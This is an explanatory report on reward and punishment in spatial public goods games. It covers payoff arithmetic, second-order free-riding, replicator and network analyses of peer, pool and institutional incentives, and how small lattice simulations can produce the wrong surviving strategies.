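# Reward and punishment in spatial public goods games: when unconditional cooperators and defectors survive

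## The game, the lattice and the problem of who pays for incentives

The public goods game is a simple model of shared effort. Each member of a group decides whether to contribute to a common pot. The pot is then multiplied by some factor and divided equally among all members, whether or not they contributed. Maintaining an irrigation channel or holding a strike works roughly like this, because people who don't help still get the water or the raise.

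Economists run the game with volunteers and real money, while biologists and physicists more often run it on a computer, with simulated players who tend to copy neighbours that earn more. In a *spatial* public goods game, the players sit on a grid or other network and meet only those near them. Many studies add players who contribute and also spend money on rewarding other contributors or fining those who shirk. Other studies leave the rewards and fines to an institution outside the game. Both kinds of study include players who pay for none of this. The *unconditional cooperator* always contributes but never rewards or punishes anyone, and the *defector* never contributes. This report examines what happens to these two, which depends on the payoffs, the grid and who bears the cost of the incentives.

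### What a contribution costs

Write G for the size of the group, n for the number of members who each put in one unit, and r for the *synergy factor*, the number that multiplies the pot before the group shares it out. Then:

- a defector earns rn/G
- a cooperator earns rn/G − 1

In a group of five with r = 3.5 and three contributors, the pot of 3 units grows to 10.5, and each member receives 2.1. Each of the two defectors keeps the full 2.1, while each contributor nets 1.1 after putting in 1.

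If one of the three contributors had kept her unit, the pot would hold 2, each share would be 1.4, and she would have 1.4 instead of 1.1. If one of the defectors had contributed, his share would rise to 2.8, but after giving up his unit he would have 1.8 instead of 2.1. Contributing lowers a player's payoff by 0.3 however many others contribute, because a unit in the pot returns only 3.5/5 = 0.7 to the person who put it there.

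The group as a whole, however, gains 2.5 units from each unit contributed, because that unit becomes 3.5, most of which goes to other people. Each member nets 2.5 if all five contribute and nothing if nobody does. This conflict between individual and group interest exists whenever r is between 1 and the group size. In a group of five, contributors get back more than they put in when r is above 5.

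In a *well-mixed* population, where anyone is equally likely to meet anyone, the 0.3 determines the outcome. Cooperators and defectors draw on the same pots on average, so defectors earn more, other players copy them, and cooperation dies out. A grid changes this because the two groups no longer draw on the same pots.

### Five groups at once

Perc, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues (2013) describe the usual arrangement in *Evolutionary dynamics of group interactions on structured populations*. Each site on a square lattice holds one player, who has four neighbours (above, below, left and right). A player and their four neighbours form a group of five. Each player also belongs to the four groups centred on their neighbours, so they play in five overlapping groups. A cooperator contributes 1 to the pot in each of these groups, and every player's total payoff is the sum of their earnings from all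 five.

At the start the computer assigns strategies at random. It then picks a player and one of that player's neighbours, compares their total payoffs, and lets one copy the other's strategy with a probability that depends on the gap:

probability of copying = 1 / (1 + exp[(own payoff − neighbour's payoff) / K])

Physicists call this the Fermi rule, after a formula of the same shape in the statistics of particles. As the noise, K, approaches zero, a player copies a neighbour who earns more and never one who earns less. When K is very large, payoffs hardly matter and the player copies about half the time. *Reward and cooperation in the spatial public goods game* (Szolnoki and Perc, 2010) uses K = 0.5, a common choice in this literature. At that value, a player copies an equally successful neighbour half the time, one who earns one unit more about 88% of the time, and one who earns one unit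 less about 12% of the time. Szolnoki and Perc attribute the errors to misjudgement and outside influences.

Players under this rule look only at how well a neighbour is doing, without working out what they would earn by changing strategy. They can adopt only strategies that a neighbour uses, so in the basic model a strategy that disappears from the grid never returns. A strategy survives if it is still present in the long run. Physicists call the set of surviving strategies, for given values of r and the other parameters, a *phase*.

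The overlapping groups also let two players who are not neighbours affect each other's payoffs, because both can belong to the same group. *Topology independent impact of noise on cooperation in spatial public goods games* (Szolnoki, Perc and Szabó, 2009) compared pairwise games with games in larger groups on several kinds of network. In the pairwise games, the best noise level for cooperators depended on whether the network contained overlapping triangles of neighbours. In the larger groups, cooperators did best with almost no noise on every network tested. The paper's explanation is that shared group membership supplies the links that a square grid otherwise lacks.

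### Clustering, and two numbers to compare against

With r = 3.5 again, a single cooperator surrounded by defectors is the only contributor in each of her five groups. She contributes 5 in total and gets back 3.5, for a net payoff of −1.5. Each defector next to her shares two of those groups with her and earns 1.4. When she compares payoffs with any of them, she will almost certainly switch to defection.

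If cooperators fill one half of the grid and defectors the other, with a straight border between them, a cooperator on the border earns 7.6 and the defector facing him earns 4.9. The cooperator still loses 0.3 on every unit he contributes, but four of his five groups contain at least four contributors, while four of the defector's five contain one or none. This time the defector will probably switch. Cooperators who cluster mostly meet one another, and so mostly benefit from one another's contributions. This advantage is called *network reciprocity*.

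But borders do not stay straight. Suppose one defector on the border switches, so that a cooperator sticks out one site into the defectors' half. That cooperator earns 3.4, while the defectors on either side, who now touch two cooperators each, earn 6.3. So the cooperators' territory grows in one place and shrinks in another, and finding the net effect takes a simulation.

On the square lattice with K = 0.5 and no rewards or punishments, Szolnoki and Perc report that cooperators survive only if r exceeds 3.74, so defectors take over at r = 3.5. Cooperators eliminate defectors only if r exceeds 5.49, and the two coexist between those values. Both thresholds come from earlier simulations by Szolnoki and colleagues, who mapped the phases across a range of r and K.

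Defectors last beyond r = 5, where contributing has become profitable for the contributor, because players copy their neighbours based on payoffs. At r = 5.2 a lone defector among cooperators would earn more by contributing, but he can't discover this by comparing payoffs. He earns 20.8, while the cooperator next to him earns 18.9 because she contributes to all five of her groups and shares two of them with him, so he sees no reason to change. The last defectors disappear only with a somewhat higher r and occasional errors in copying.

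The thresholds of 3.74 and 5.49 are measurements for one set-up, taken on grids large enough that strategies do not die out by chance. With less noise, the lower threshold falls. Takiguchi and Nemoto (2026), in *Approximate master equations for the spatial public goods game*, studied a random network on which each player has four neighbours but collects a payoff from only one group. Without noise, cooperators on this network survived from r = 2.5, and defectors never died out, however high r was. They also point out that earlier work had located the thresholds only numerically, so their exact values remain unknown.

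These thresholds are still useful because so many studies of reward and punishment use that set-up. If contributors of any kind survive at r = 3.5 once a study adds fines, the fines are responsible, because everyone would otherwise end up a defector. Survival at r = 4.4 is weaker evidence, since unconditional cooperators survive there without incentives and only their disappearance needs explaining. Above 5.49, defectors would die out even without an incentive. Szolnoki and Perc chose 2.0, 3.5 and 4.4 as their low, intermediate and high values of r with these thresholds in mind.

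### Who pays for the incentives

In the five-player example, a contribution costs its giver 0.3, so any fine for defecting or reward for contributing that is worth more than 0.3 makes contributing the better choice. The sociologist Pamela Oliver (1980), in *Rewards and Punishments as Selective Incentives for Collective Action*, showed more generally that cooperation becomes rational once the reward and the punishment together exceed the expected net cost of cooperating. Only their total matters to the person deciding whether to contribute.

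*Enforcers* supply the incentives by contributing to the pot and also paying to reward or punish others. Rewarders pay to raise the payoffs of other contributors. Peer punishers pay each time they fine a defector. Pool punishers pay into a punishment fund in advance, whether or not anyone needs punishing. *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons* (Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues, 2010) compares pool punishment to paying towards a police force, and peer punishment to taking the law into one's own hands. β usually denotes the fine or reward and γ its cost to the giver, though some papers assign the letters differently.

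Suppose one of the three contributors in the earlier group of five is a peer punisher who fines each defector β = 0.6 at a cost of γ = 0.2 per fine. Each defector's payoff drops from 2.1 to 1.5. A defector who contributed instead would earn 1.8, so the fine makes contributing the better choice. The punisher, having paid for two fines, is left with 0.7, while the two unconditional cooperators still have 1.1 each. If a defector does start contributing, each of these cooperators gains another 0.7 without having spent anything on punishment. Anyone choosing which of the three contributors to copy would therefore copy one of the two who do not punish. If the punisher does the same, the fines stop and the defectors earn 2.1 again.

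*Second-order free-riding* means contributing to the public good while leaving others to pay for the incentives that protect it. The idea is older than the simulations. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that self-interested people in large groups will not act for a common goal unless each gets a separate reward or penalty, which he called a selective incentive. Oliver argued that someone who uses her own resources to make others cooperate is herself providing a public good, so she is also tempted to let somebody else do it. The social psychologist Toshio Yamagishi made the same point about sanctions in 1986, and Price, Cosmides and Tooby (2002) cite him in concluding that second-order free-riders should be evolutionarily fitter than punishers. The phrase appears in the title of Heckathorn (1989), *Collective Action and the Second-Order Free-Rider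 Problem*.

None of this proves that enforcement must collapse, and Oliver and Heckathorn, who helped frame the problem, were fairly hopeful about it. Oliver insisted that paying for an incentive and paying into the pot are different decisions with different costs. It can be rational to threaten a strikebreaker, for example, even where joining the strike would not be rational without threats. She also noted that people sometimes reward the enforcers, as when a charity campaign gives a lunch for the managers who collect from their staff. Heckathorn found second-order cooperation surprisingly robust compared with first-order cooperation, and saw a useful role for hypocrites, who shirk the common task but press others to do it. Shinada and Yamagishi (2007), in *Punishing free riders*, describe another reply, that the cost of punishing shrinks at each higher level (punishing those who do not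 punish, and so on) until it is small enough to bear.

Sigmund and colleagues are less sure that punishing second-order free-riders helps, because it invites third-order free-riders, who leave *that* job to others, and the regress has no obvious end. Peer punishers also have nobody to fine in a group where everybody contributes, so they look exactly like unconditional cooperators and earn the same payoff. The number of non-punishers can then drift upwards by chance until defectors are able to return unpunished. Pool punishers can still be recognised in such a group because they visibly pay into the fund, but they go on paying when there is nobody to punish.

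Rewarding also becomes a greater burden on the enforcer as cooperation spreads, whereas punishing becomes a smaller one. Oliver considered a reward and a punishment of equal value M in a group of n people, k of whom cooperate. Rewarding the cooperators requires Mk in total and punishing the rest requires M(n − k), so rewarding requires less when fewer than half cooperate and punishing requires less when more than half do. One would therefore expect unconditional cooperators to have a larger advantage over rewarders when cooperation is widespread.

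### Survival of cooperation and survival of the cooperator

Enforcers also contribute, so cooperation can remain widespread on a grid even after they have replaced every unconditional cooperator. Papers often report a single "cooperation level" that counts all contributors together, and this figure can rise even as unconditional cooperators, who only contribute, go extinct. Defectors may or may not be present, whether or not unconditional cooperators survive.

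Whether an outcome counts as a success depends on what the researcher wants to explain. Perc (2012), in *Sustainable institutionalized punishment requires elimination of second-order free-riders*, favors the punishing institution and regards unconditional cooperators as a greater obstacle to it than defectors. By that standard, the disappearance of unconditional cooperators is a success. For a researcher asking whether people who contribute but don't pay for enforcement can survive, the same result means they cannot.

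The term "incentivised cooperation" needs similar care because it covers both cooperators who give incentives and those who receive them. *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) applies it to models in which some players punish or reward others by giving up some of their own payoff, and then adds an institution that can pay or fine players of any type. The game is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a two-player relative of the public goods game, but the distinction also applies to the public goods game. Players who punish must earn enough for others to copy them, and can lose out to neighbours who do not punish. The institution earns no payoff and cannot be copied, so no strategy can drive it out. If it pays a bonus to unconditional cooperators, they no longer depend on enforcers among their neighbours, and their survival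 does not show whether second-order free-riding is advantageous. An institution may also direct its money to the enforcers, who then both give and receive incentives.

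## What mathematical analysis predicts, without and with a network

Mathematicians usually study reward and punishment first in a population without neighbourhoods, because they can then write down exact equations. They imagine a very large, well-mixed population that forms groups at random to play the public goods game, and in which strategies that earn more spread. The *replicator equation* gives the speed. If x is the share of players who use a strategy, then

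change in x per unit of time = x × (average payoff of the strategy − average payoff of the population)

A strategy grows if it earns more than the average and shrinks if it earns less.

Let x be the share of unconditional cooperators, y the share of defectors and z the share of enforcers. The population's average payoff affects the growth of x and z equally, so it cancels in the ratio x/z. This ratio grows at a rate equal to the cooperators' payoff minus the enforcers' payoff, so cooperators gain on enforcers whenever they earn more.

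### Three payoff gaps

Cooperators and enforcers both contribute and, in a well-mixed population, meet the same mixture of co-players, so they earn the same from the pot and collect the same rewards from others. Their payoffs differ only by what the enforcer spends. In the earlier example of a group of G = 5 with r = 3.5, a contribution costs its giver 0.3. Here, each fine or reward is worth β = 0.6 and costs the enforcer γ = 0.2.

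- A peer punisher pays γ for each defector among her G − 1 co-players. On average (G − 1)y of them defect, so the gap is γ(G − 1)y, or 0.8y.
- A pool punisher pays a fee of γ into the fund in every game, so the gap is always γ, or 0.2.
- A peer rewarder pays γ for each contributor among her co-players, so the gap is γ(G − 1)(1 − y), or 0.8(1 − y).

The peer and pool costs follow the payoffs in *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons*. In numbers, an unconditional cooperator out-earns an enforcer by this much per game:

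| Share of defectors | Peer punishment | Pool punishment | Peer reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 40% | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| 5% | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| 0% | 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

In a well-mixed population, enforcers never earn more than unconditional cooperators. Only peer punishers can earn as much, and only once the defectors have gone.

### How defectors come back

With peer punishment, a defector saves 0.3 by not contributing but loses 0.6 to each punisher among his four co-players, or 2.4z on average, where z is the fraction of punishers in the population. Cooperators therefore earn more than defectors whenever z exceeds 1/8. Once punishers have eliminated the defectors, cooperators and punishers earn the same, so any mixture of the two stays constant under the replicator equation. As long as z is above 1/8, a few new defectors will earn less than the others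 and disappear. In an infinite population, unconditional cooperators can thus survive beside peer punishers indefinitely, without defectors.

In a finite population, however, the mixture drifts. Sigmund and colleagues estimate that a single non-punisher's strategy has a 1/M chance of eventually taking over a population of M punishers. If drift brings the punishers below 12.5%, defectors earn more than cooperators and start to spread. Punishers then earn the least, because they also pay to fine the defectors.

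Failed invasions by defectors also shift the population from punishers toward cooperators, because punishers give up some of their payoff to fine defectors and cooperators do not. If half the population punishes and 1% switches to defection, the defectors die out, but by then the ratio of cooperators to punishers has risen by about 0.9%. If only a fifth of the population punishes, the defectors last longer and the ratio rises by about 5%. Punishers also cannot easily recover from a collapse. In a population of only punishers and defectors, punishers must make up more than 34% to earn more than defectors, because each punisher has so many defectors to fine.

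Pool punishers decline without any bad luck, because cooperators earn 0.2 more than pool punishers even when nobody defects. In a population without defectors, this takes cooperators from 1% to 99% in 46 units of time. One unit is the time in which a strategy that earns 1 more than average grows by a factor of about 2.7. Once the pool punishers are gone, defectors earn 0.3 more than cooperators and go from 1% to 99% in another 31 units.

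Rewarders decline fastest. In a population consisting only of rewarders, each receives 2.4 per game from her four co-players and pays them 0.8. A lone defector receives no rewards and earns 1.3 less than a rewarder, so he cannot spread. But a lone cooperator receives the 2.4 and pays nothing, so he earns 0.8 more than a rewarder. With that advantage, cooperators could go from 1% to 99% of the population in under 12 units of time, and defectors can return as soon as rewarders fall below 12.5%. Rewarders can establish themselves among defectors more easily than punishers can, needing 19% of the population rather than 34%, because at that stage they have few contributors to reward.

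Sigmund and colleagues found that with either peer or pool punishment, only defectors remain in the long run if everyone has to take part in the game.

### Fining the second-order free-riders

Fining cooperators who do not pay for enforcement would remove the gap. This is practical with pool punishment because payments into the fund are visible before the game begins. Sigmund and colleagues set both the fee and the fine per punisher at 0.7 in groups of five, so a lone cooperator among pool punishers saves the 0.7 fee but loses 2.8 in fines. Neither cooperators nor defectors can invade, and when participation is voluntary, pool punishers dominate the population almost all the time.

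The same rule did not help peer punishers. They can tell that someone has failed to punish only when the group contains a defector. When new strategies appear rarely, the population almost never contains punishers, cooperators and defectors at once, so punishers almost never impose the extra fine.

Pool punishment is stable, but it lowers earnings. With r = 3 and a contribution of 1, members of a society of peer punishers each earn 2 per game, while members of a society of pool punishers earn 1.3 because they keep paying the fee. Pool punishment also protects cooperation by eliminating unconditional cooperators, one of the two strategies whose survival is in question. It works only if the punishment fund already exists. A single pool punisher among defectors pays both the contribution and the fee but can hardly fine anyone effectively, so defectors still prevailed in a compulsory game.

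### The option to stay out

*Via Freedom to Coercion* (Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues, 2007) proposed that punishment can become established if people may opt out of the joint enterprise. Those who opt out earn a small fixed income, which is more than they would get in a group of defectors but less than in a cooperating group.

This sets up a cycle. Defectors replace cooperators, as usual. When nearly everyone defects, there are almost no contributions to exploit, and players do better by staying out. When nearly everyone stays out, a single contributor finds no partners and earns the same as the rest. If a second contributor appears by chance, the two can play together, and in the model of Sigmund and colleagues they earn 2 each, compared with 1 for staying out. Contributors then spread until defectors return.

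Punishers can start from a population of non-participants in the same way. Each turn of the cycle gives them another chance, and once peer punishers are established, only drift removes them. Sigmund and colleagues calculated that in a population of 92, peer punishers dominate 94% of the time, and cooperators, defectors and non-participants 2% each. Pool punishers who do not fine cooperators dominate only a seventh of the time, because cooperators replace them directly. The other three strategies then dominate two sevenths of the time each.

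These figures assume that players almost never try a strategy at random, so the population nearly always consists of one strategy. Cooperators and defectors "survive" in the sense that each takes over the population some of the time. More frequent random switching can change the result. When it occurred in about 1% of updates, peer punishment without fines for cooperators broke down and non-participants prevailed.

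People also cannot always opt out. EvoLudo's *Via Freedom to Coercion*, a tutorial on the 2007 model, gives climate protection as an example of a game in which everyone must take part and defection is widespread.

The option also makes an outside institution cheaper to run. Sasaki, Brännström and colleagues (2012), in *The take-it-or-leave-it option allows small penalties to overcome social dilemmas*, studied an authority that charges everyone who joins, which rules out second-order free-riding. The authority sets a fixed amount per participant and either shares the total among the contributors as a reward or takes it from the defectors as a fine. In this version, a contributor gets nothing back from her own contribution, so contributing costs her the full 1.

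In a compulsory game with groups of five, the total fine is five times the amount per participant. A lone defector bears all of it, so 0.2 per participant is enough to deter him. If all five defect, one who switches to contributing avoids only a fifth of the total, so the amount per participant must reach 1 to make switching worthwhile. Between 0.2 and 1, the outcome depends on the initial share of cooperators. The formulas in Sasaki (2013), *The evolution of cooperation through institutional incentives and optional participation*, imply that at 0.5, cooperators take over if they start above about 52% of the population, and defectors take over otherwise.

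Rewards have the opposite effect. A lone contributor collects the whole reward and gains if it exceeds 0.2, whereas five contributors each get a fifth of it. With a reward of 0.5, the population settles at about 48% cooperators and 52% defectors, whatever the starting mix. So an institution that divides a fixed reward among contributors can sustain both unconditional cooperators and defectors even without a network.

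If people can stay out, fines slightly above 0.2 eventually lead to full cooperation from any starting point. In a population of defectors, non-participants take over first, then cooperators replace them, and the fine stops defectors from returning. This is a fifth of the incentive that the compulsory game requires, or 1/G of it in general. Letting people stay out adds little to the effect of rewards, which must reach 1 to stop defectors from invading a cooperating population.

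### Returns that rise with contributions

The analyses so far assume that r is fixed. In *Evolutionary dynamics in state-feedback public goods games with peer punishment*, Wang, Chen and Szolnoki (2025) let r rise with the share of contributors, just as the unit cost of production falls with scale. They considered a global version, in which r depends on the whole population, and a local one, in which it depends on the group.

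Suppose r starts at 3.5 and rises to 4.5 when everyone contributes, and fines are 0.6. Without feedback, punishers must make up at least 12.5% of the population to keep defectors out. With global feedback, they need to make up only 4.2%. With local feedback, no punishers are needed, because a defector lowers the return in their own group. In a group of five contributors, each earns 4.5 − 1 = 3.5. If one defects, the group's r drops to 4.3 and the defector receives only 3.44 from the other four contributions.

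A constant r of 4.5 would also lower the requirement to 4.2%, so the global result is less impressive than it looks. The local version adds something because a defector lowers his own return. In both versions, the payoff gap between cooperators and punishers is still γ(G − 1)y, so punishers still decline relative to cooperators whenever defectors are present. Feedback makes punishers less necessary, and when it is local and strong enough, unconditional cooperators can survive without them. But a population of defectors also remains stable, so cooperation has to be common at the start.

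Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns*, allowed r to depend in any way on the group's membership, in a finite well-mixed population. They assumed *weak selection*, which means that payoffs only slightly influence whom a player copies. Without punishers, only the value of r in all-cooperator groups mattered. This is because any mixed group gives cooperators and defectors the same share of the pot, and over all possible populations the two types are in such groups equally often.

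With punishers added, the value of r in a group of only punishers matters too. If the two values are equal, the population is 100, groups have five members and imposing a fine of 0.1 costs 0.01, selection favours punishers when r exceeds 4.26 and cooperators only when r exceeds 5.21, the same threshold as without punishers. Selection favours a strategy if it is present more than a third of the time. Punishers do better than cooperators at any r.

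This apparent solution to second-order free-riding depends largely on the assumption that new strategies appear so rarely that the population never contains more than two at a time. Cooperators therefore never meet punishers and defectors together, which is the only situation in which they earn more than peer punishers. The study also shows that when r is high enough, returns from the common pot in all-punisher groups can offset the cost of punishment.

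### An outside institution on a regular network

Much of the exact work on networks replaces enforcers with an institution that rewards cooperators or punishes defectors. This work usually covers a two-player game on a *regular* network, where every player has the same number of neighbours, k. A cooperator gives up c to provide a neighbour with a benefit b, and a defector gives nothing. For each interaction, the institution adds β to a cooperator's payoff or subtracts β from a defector's.

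Players change strategy by *death–birth updating*, in which a randomly chosen player is replaced by a copy of one of their neighbours. Neighbours with higher payoffs are more likely to be copied, but under weak selection this advantage is small, so the outcome is mostly random.

Random copying alone puts players of the same type next to each other, since a copy always appears beside the original. *Pair approximation* estimates the strength of this effect by tracking how often each pair of types are neighbours and ignoring larger patterns. By this estimate, the probability that a neighbour is a cooperator is 1/(k − 1) higher for a cooperator than for a defector, where k is the number of neighbours each player has. With four neighbours, the difference is a third.

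Now compare a cooperator and a defector who both border the vacant place. Each has k − 1 other neighbours, and among these the cooperator has on average (k − 1) × 1/(k − 1) = 1 more cooperator than the defector has. That brings her an additional b. Against this, she pays c in each of her k interactions, and the institution improves her position by β in each of them. She has the better chance of filling the place if

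b − ck + βk > 0, that is, if β > c − b/k

With b = 2, c = 1 and k = 4, a cooperator gains 2 from clustering and gives away 4, so the institution must make up the remaining 2 over four interactions, or 0.5 in each. *Optimization of institutional incentives for cooperation in structured populations* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) obtained the same condition. With β = 0, the condition becomes b/c > k, the well-known rule for cooperation on networks without incentives.

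A reward and a fine have the same threshold because only the difference between the two payoffs matters. Raising the cooperator's payoff by βk changes that difference by the same amount as lowering the defector's by βk.

The result depends heavily on how players update their strategies. Under *pairwise comparison*, which includes the Fermi rule used in most lattice simulations, a cooperator competes with a defector who is her neighbour. She still has one more cooperator than the defector does among her other neighbours, which brings her b, but she also gives the defector b and gets nothing in return. The two benefits cancel, so the institution must cover the whole cost of cooperating, and β must exceed c, which is 1 in the example. Wang, Chen and colleagues found this threshold for pairwise comparison and for birth–death updating, in which a player first reproduces and then replaces a neighbour.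 For imitation updating, in which a player may also keep their own strategy, the threshold was c − b/(k + 2), or about 0.67.

### Equal thresholds, unequal bills

An incentive set exactly at the threshold doesn't increase cooperation, and one set far above it costs more than necessary. Wang, Chen and colleagues looked for the incentive that brings the population to a target level of cooperation at the lowest cost, which they measured as the square of the institution's spending, added up over time. The best incentive was twice the threshold throughout the process, for all four update rules and for both rewards and fines. In the example with death–birth updating, this is 1.

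Cooperation spreads at a speed proportional to β minus the threshold, while the cost per unit of time is proportional to β². The total cost is therefore proportional to β²/(β − threshold), which is smallest when β is twice the threshold, however many cooperators there are at the time. This result depends on squaring the spending. If the institution counted spending without squaring it, the total would be proportional to β/(β − threshold), and a larger incentive would always be cheaper under the same equation.

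With rewards and fines at this level, as in Oliver's comparison, the total cost of rewards rises as cooperation spreads and the total cost of fines falls. According to the formulas of Wang, Chen and colleagues, raising cooperation from 50% to 99% costs nearly 18 times as much with rewards as with fines by the squared measure, and nearly 6 times as much in plain money. Rewards are cheaper only if the initial share of cooperators is below the share of defectors that the institution will accept at the end, here 1%. Simulations on random, small-world and scale-free networks supported the results for regular networks.

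Duong and Han (2021), in *Cost efficiency of institutional incentives in finite populations*, pointed out that earlier calculations of this kind ignore chance and mutation, which can bring defectors back and make the institution pay again. They proved that, in a finite well-mixed population, rewards cost less than fines if the incentive is smaller than a cooperator's payoff disadvantage, and more if it is larger. This is because a smaller incentive leaves few cooperators to reward, while a larger one leaves few defectors to fine. The disadvantage is about 0.33 in a public goods game with 100 players, groups of five and r = 3.5.

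The cheapest scheme for the institution may not be the best one for the players. A fine costs the institution money and also destroys some of the defector's payoff, whereas the money spent on a reward goes to a player. In *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment*, Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2026) calculated total payoffs minus the institution's spending, again for well-mixed cooperators and defectors. They found that the incentive that maximises this figure can differ from the one that minimises cost.

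### Public goods games, with and without enforcers

The method of counting neighbours also works for the public goods game, in which each player belongs to k + 1 overlapping groups. For example, suppose a cooperator and a defector both border a vacant place under death–birth updating, with k = 4 and r = 3.5. They share the group centred on that place and receive the same amount from it. The cooperator's other four groups receive on average seven more contributions than the defector's other four, with four coming from her and three from her more cooperative surroundings. These seven return 7 × 0.7 = 4.9 to her, but she contributes 5 in total, so an institution has to add only 0.1, or 0.02 per game.

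Under pairwise comparison, the two players are neighbours and share two groups. The cooperator's other three groups hold five more contributions than the defector's, and these extra contributions return 3.5. This leaves her 1.5 short over five games, or 0.3 per game, which equals the net cost of contributing in a well-mixed population. *Evolutionary dynamics of any multiplayer game on regular graphs* (Wang, Perc and Szolnoki, 2024) proves more generally that, under weak selection and pairwise comparison, cooperators in this game need r > k + 1 on a regular network, just as they do without one.

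The same study is unusual in including enforcers. Because the network does not help cooperators against defectors in this setting, any effect it has must come from the punishers. With γ = 0.2 and β = 0.6, peer punishers facing only defectors win on the network if they make up more than 28% of the population, compared with 34% in a well-mixed population. The network helps punishers when β is above 0.35 and hinders them when β is below that.

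A more important difference appears when fines are large. In a well-mixed population, a rare punisher meets only defectors. She pays to fine all four, and nobody else fines them, so she earns 1.1 less than a defector who has escaped her however large the fine is. On the network, about a third of her neighbours are punishers even when punishers are rare overall, because of random copying. They fine the same defectors together. Wang, Perc and Szolnoki calculated how large β must be for rare punishers to spread among defectors:

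β > (k + 1)/3 × [c − rc/(k + 1) + kγ] − γ

In the example, this threshold is 1.63. Above it, defectors die out from any starting mixture of the three strategies, and unconditional cooperators survive alongside the punishers. These two strategies then earn the same payoff, so their shares change only by chance. The proof assumes an infinite population, so it does not rule out drift eventually removing the punishers on a finite network.

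The analysis of pool punishment assumes that a defector pays a single fine β if at least one co-player supports the fund. The threshold for β is then (k + 1)/2 × [c − rc/(k + 1) + γ], or 1.25 in the example. Below it, defectors take over when all three strategies are present. Above it, pool punishers replace defectors, cooperators replace pool punishers because they save the fee, and defectors replace cooperators. This *cyclic dominance*, as in rock-paper-scissors, keeps all three strategies in the population. In a well-mixed population, defectors take over however large the fine is. A network can therefore allow unconditional cooperators to survive under either form of punishment, but under pool punishment defectors survive too.

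### What weak selection leaves out

These results are less realistic because they assume weak selection, under which players form clusters by copying one another almost at random and the game doesn't influence the clusters' shape. On the lattice, players respond strongly to payoffs, so the shape of a border affects who advances.

For pairwise comparison with four neighbours, weak-selection theory predicts that cooperators survive only if r > 5, whereas the threshold in lattice simulations with K = 0.5 was 3.74. Without incentives, the theory predicts that cooperators disappear when r is between these values, but in the simulations they coexist with defectors.

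Wang, Perc and Szolnoki compared their thresholds with earlier simulations of punishment at this stronger level of selection. In both, peer punishers and cooperators coexisted when fines were large and cost little to impose, and pool punishment produced cycles. But the boundaries differed, and the simulations of peer punishment also had a region where cooperators, defectors and punishers all persisted. The weak-selection theory has no such region. It predicts either defectors alone or a mixture of cooperators and punishers, and at intermediate fines the outcome depends on the starting point.

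## How lattice simulations are run and how they mislead

When players respond strongly to payoffs, the equations no longer give reliable answers, so researchers simulate the game on a computer and see which strategies survive. These simulations are easy to program, but finding the right survivors is harder. Each run covers a limited grid for a limited time from one starting arrangement, and any of these limits can eliminate a strategy that would otherwise have lasted.

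### One run, step by step

Szolnoki, Szabó and Perc (2011) used the standard procedure in *Phase diagrams for the spatial public goods game with pool punishment*. Each player starts as an unconditional cooperator, a defector or a pool punisher with equal probability. The lattice wraps around, so players on the right edge are neighbours of those on the left. The simulation then repeatedly picks a random player and one of that player's neighbours at random, and applies the Fermi rule to the pair with K = 0.5.

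A *Monte Carlo step*, the unit of time, consists of as many of these updates as there are players, which is 160,000 on a lattice of side 400. On average, each player gets one chance per step to change strategy, but in any one step about 37% get none and some get several.

A program could also let all players update at once, but Perc and colleagues warn that this can produce spurious results, especially without noise. Simultaneous updates can preserve symmetrical patterns that would break up if players updated at slightly different times.

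The first steps mostly reflect the random start, so researchers discard them and average the share of each strategy over a later period. Szolnoki and colleagues used lattices with sides from 200 to 5,000 (25 million players). They let the population settle for 10,000 to 10 million steps, then averaged over about as many. The lattice size and number of steps depended on how large the patches of each strategy grew and how close the strategies were to extinction.

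### From single runs to a phase diagram

One run shows which strategies survive for one combination of r, fine and cost. To draw a phase diagram, researchers fix r and the cost, raise the fine in small steps and note where the set of survivors changes. They repeat this for many costs, plot the points with the fine on one axis and the cost on the other, and connect them to form the boundaries between regions. Each region corresponds to one set of survivors.

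At the edge of a region, a strategy can disappear through a *continuous* transition, in which its share shrinks gradually to zero, or a *discontinuous* one, in which its share jumps. Without incentives, the transition is continuous, and the share of cooperators falls smoothly from 100% at r = 5.49 to zero at r = 3.74. Szolnoki and Perc found a clear discontinuous case with rewarders at r = 4.4 and a cost of 0.001. Unconditional cooperators replaced the rewarders when the reward was 0.003, but rewarders replaced the cooperators when it was 0.004. The defectors' share settled early and was about the same in both runs. The two contributing strategies were competing for the remaining space, and the one that did slightly better against defectors eventually filled it.

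Simulations can give misleading results near either kind of transition. Near a continuous transition, the weaker strategy survives only in small numbers, and random fluctuations can eliminate it. Near a discontinuous transition, two end states can each persist alone, so the result may depend on which one forms first.

### A wrong survivor

Szolnoki and colleagues give an example with r = 2.0, a fee of 0.1 per group for pool punishers and a fine of 0.79. A defector pays the fine in every group that contains at least one pool punisher. Along a straight border between two strategies, the payoffs work out as follows:

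| Border | Payoffs | Likely to advance |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperators and defectors | 2.2 and 2.8 | Defectors |
| Defectors and pool punishers | −0.36 and 1.7 | Pool punishers |
| Pool punishers and cooperators | 4.5 and 5.0 | Cooperators |

When the researchers started from a random arrangement on a lattice of side 390, only pool punishers were left after 1,000 steps. One would expect all three strategies to survive under this cyclic dominance, with each replacing another across the grid.

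The cooperators almost certainly died out first, since otherwise they would have replaced the pool punishers. At r = 2.0, cooperators last only if they can keep moving into territory that pool punishers hold, and a random initial mixture contains no such territory.

The researchers then ran the same lattice with the same payoffs, but started from large solid blocks of each strategy, arranged so that every strategy bordered the others. All three were still present after 3,750 steps. When the researchers put the two end states side by side, the three-strategy pattern replaced the pool punishers within 1,600 steps. The first result therefore arose because the lattice was too small. A random start led to the correct end state only on lattices with a side above 1,500, which hold about 15 times as many players as the first one. On a lattice that large, all three strategies survive together somewhere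 for long enough to start the cycle, which then spreads.

Unconditional cooperators and defectors both survive under pool punishment, but someone who had run only the small lattice would have concluded that it eliminates them. Nothing in that run would have revealed the error, because a strategy that dies out cannot return.

### Testing end states against each other

For the same reason, any end state of a game with fewer strategies is also a possible end state of the full game. Three strategies can form seven sets of survivors, and eight can form 255. Many of these sets don't last, but a random start doesn't give the rest an equal chance, because some patterns take much longer to form than others.

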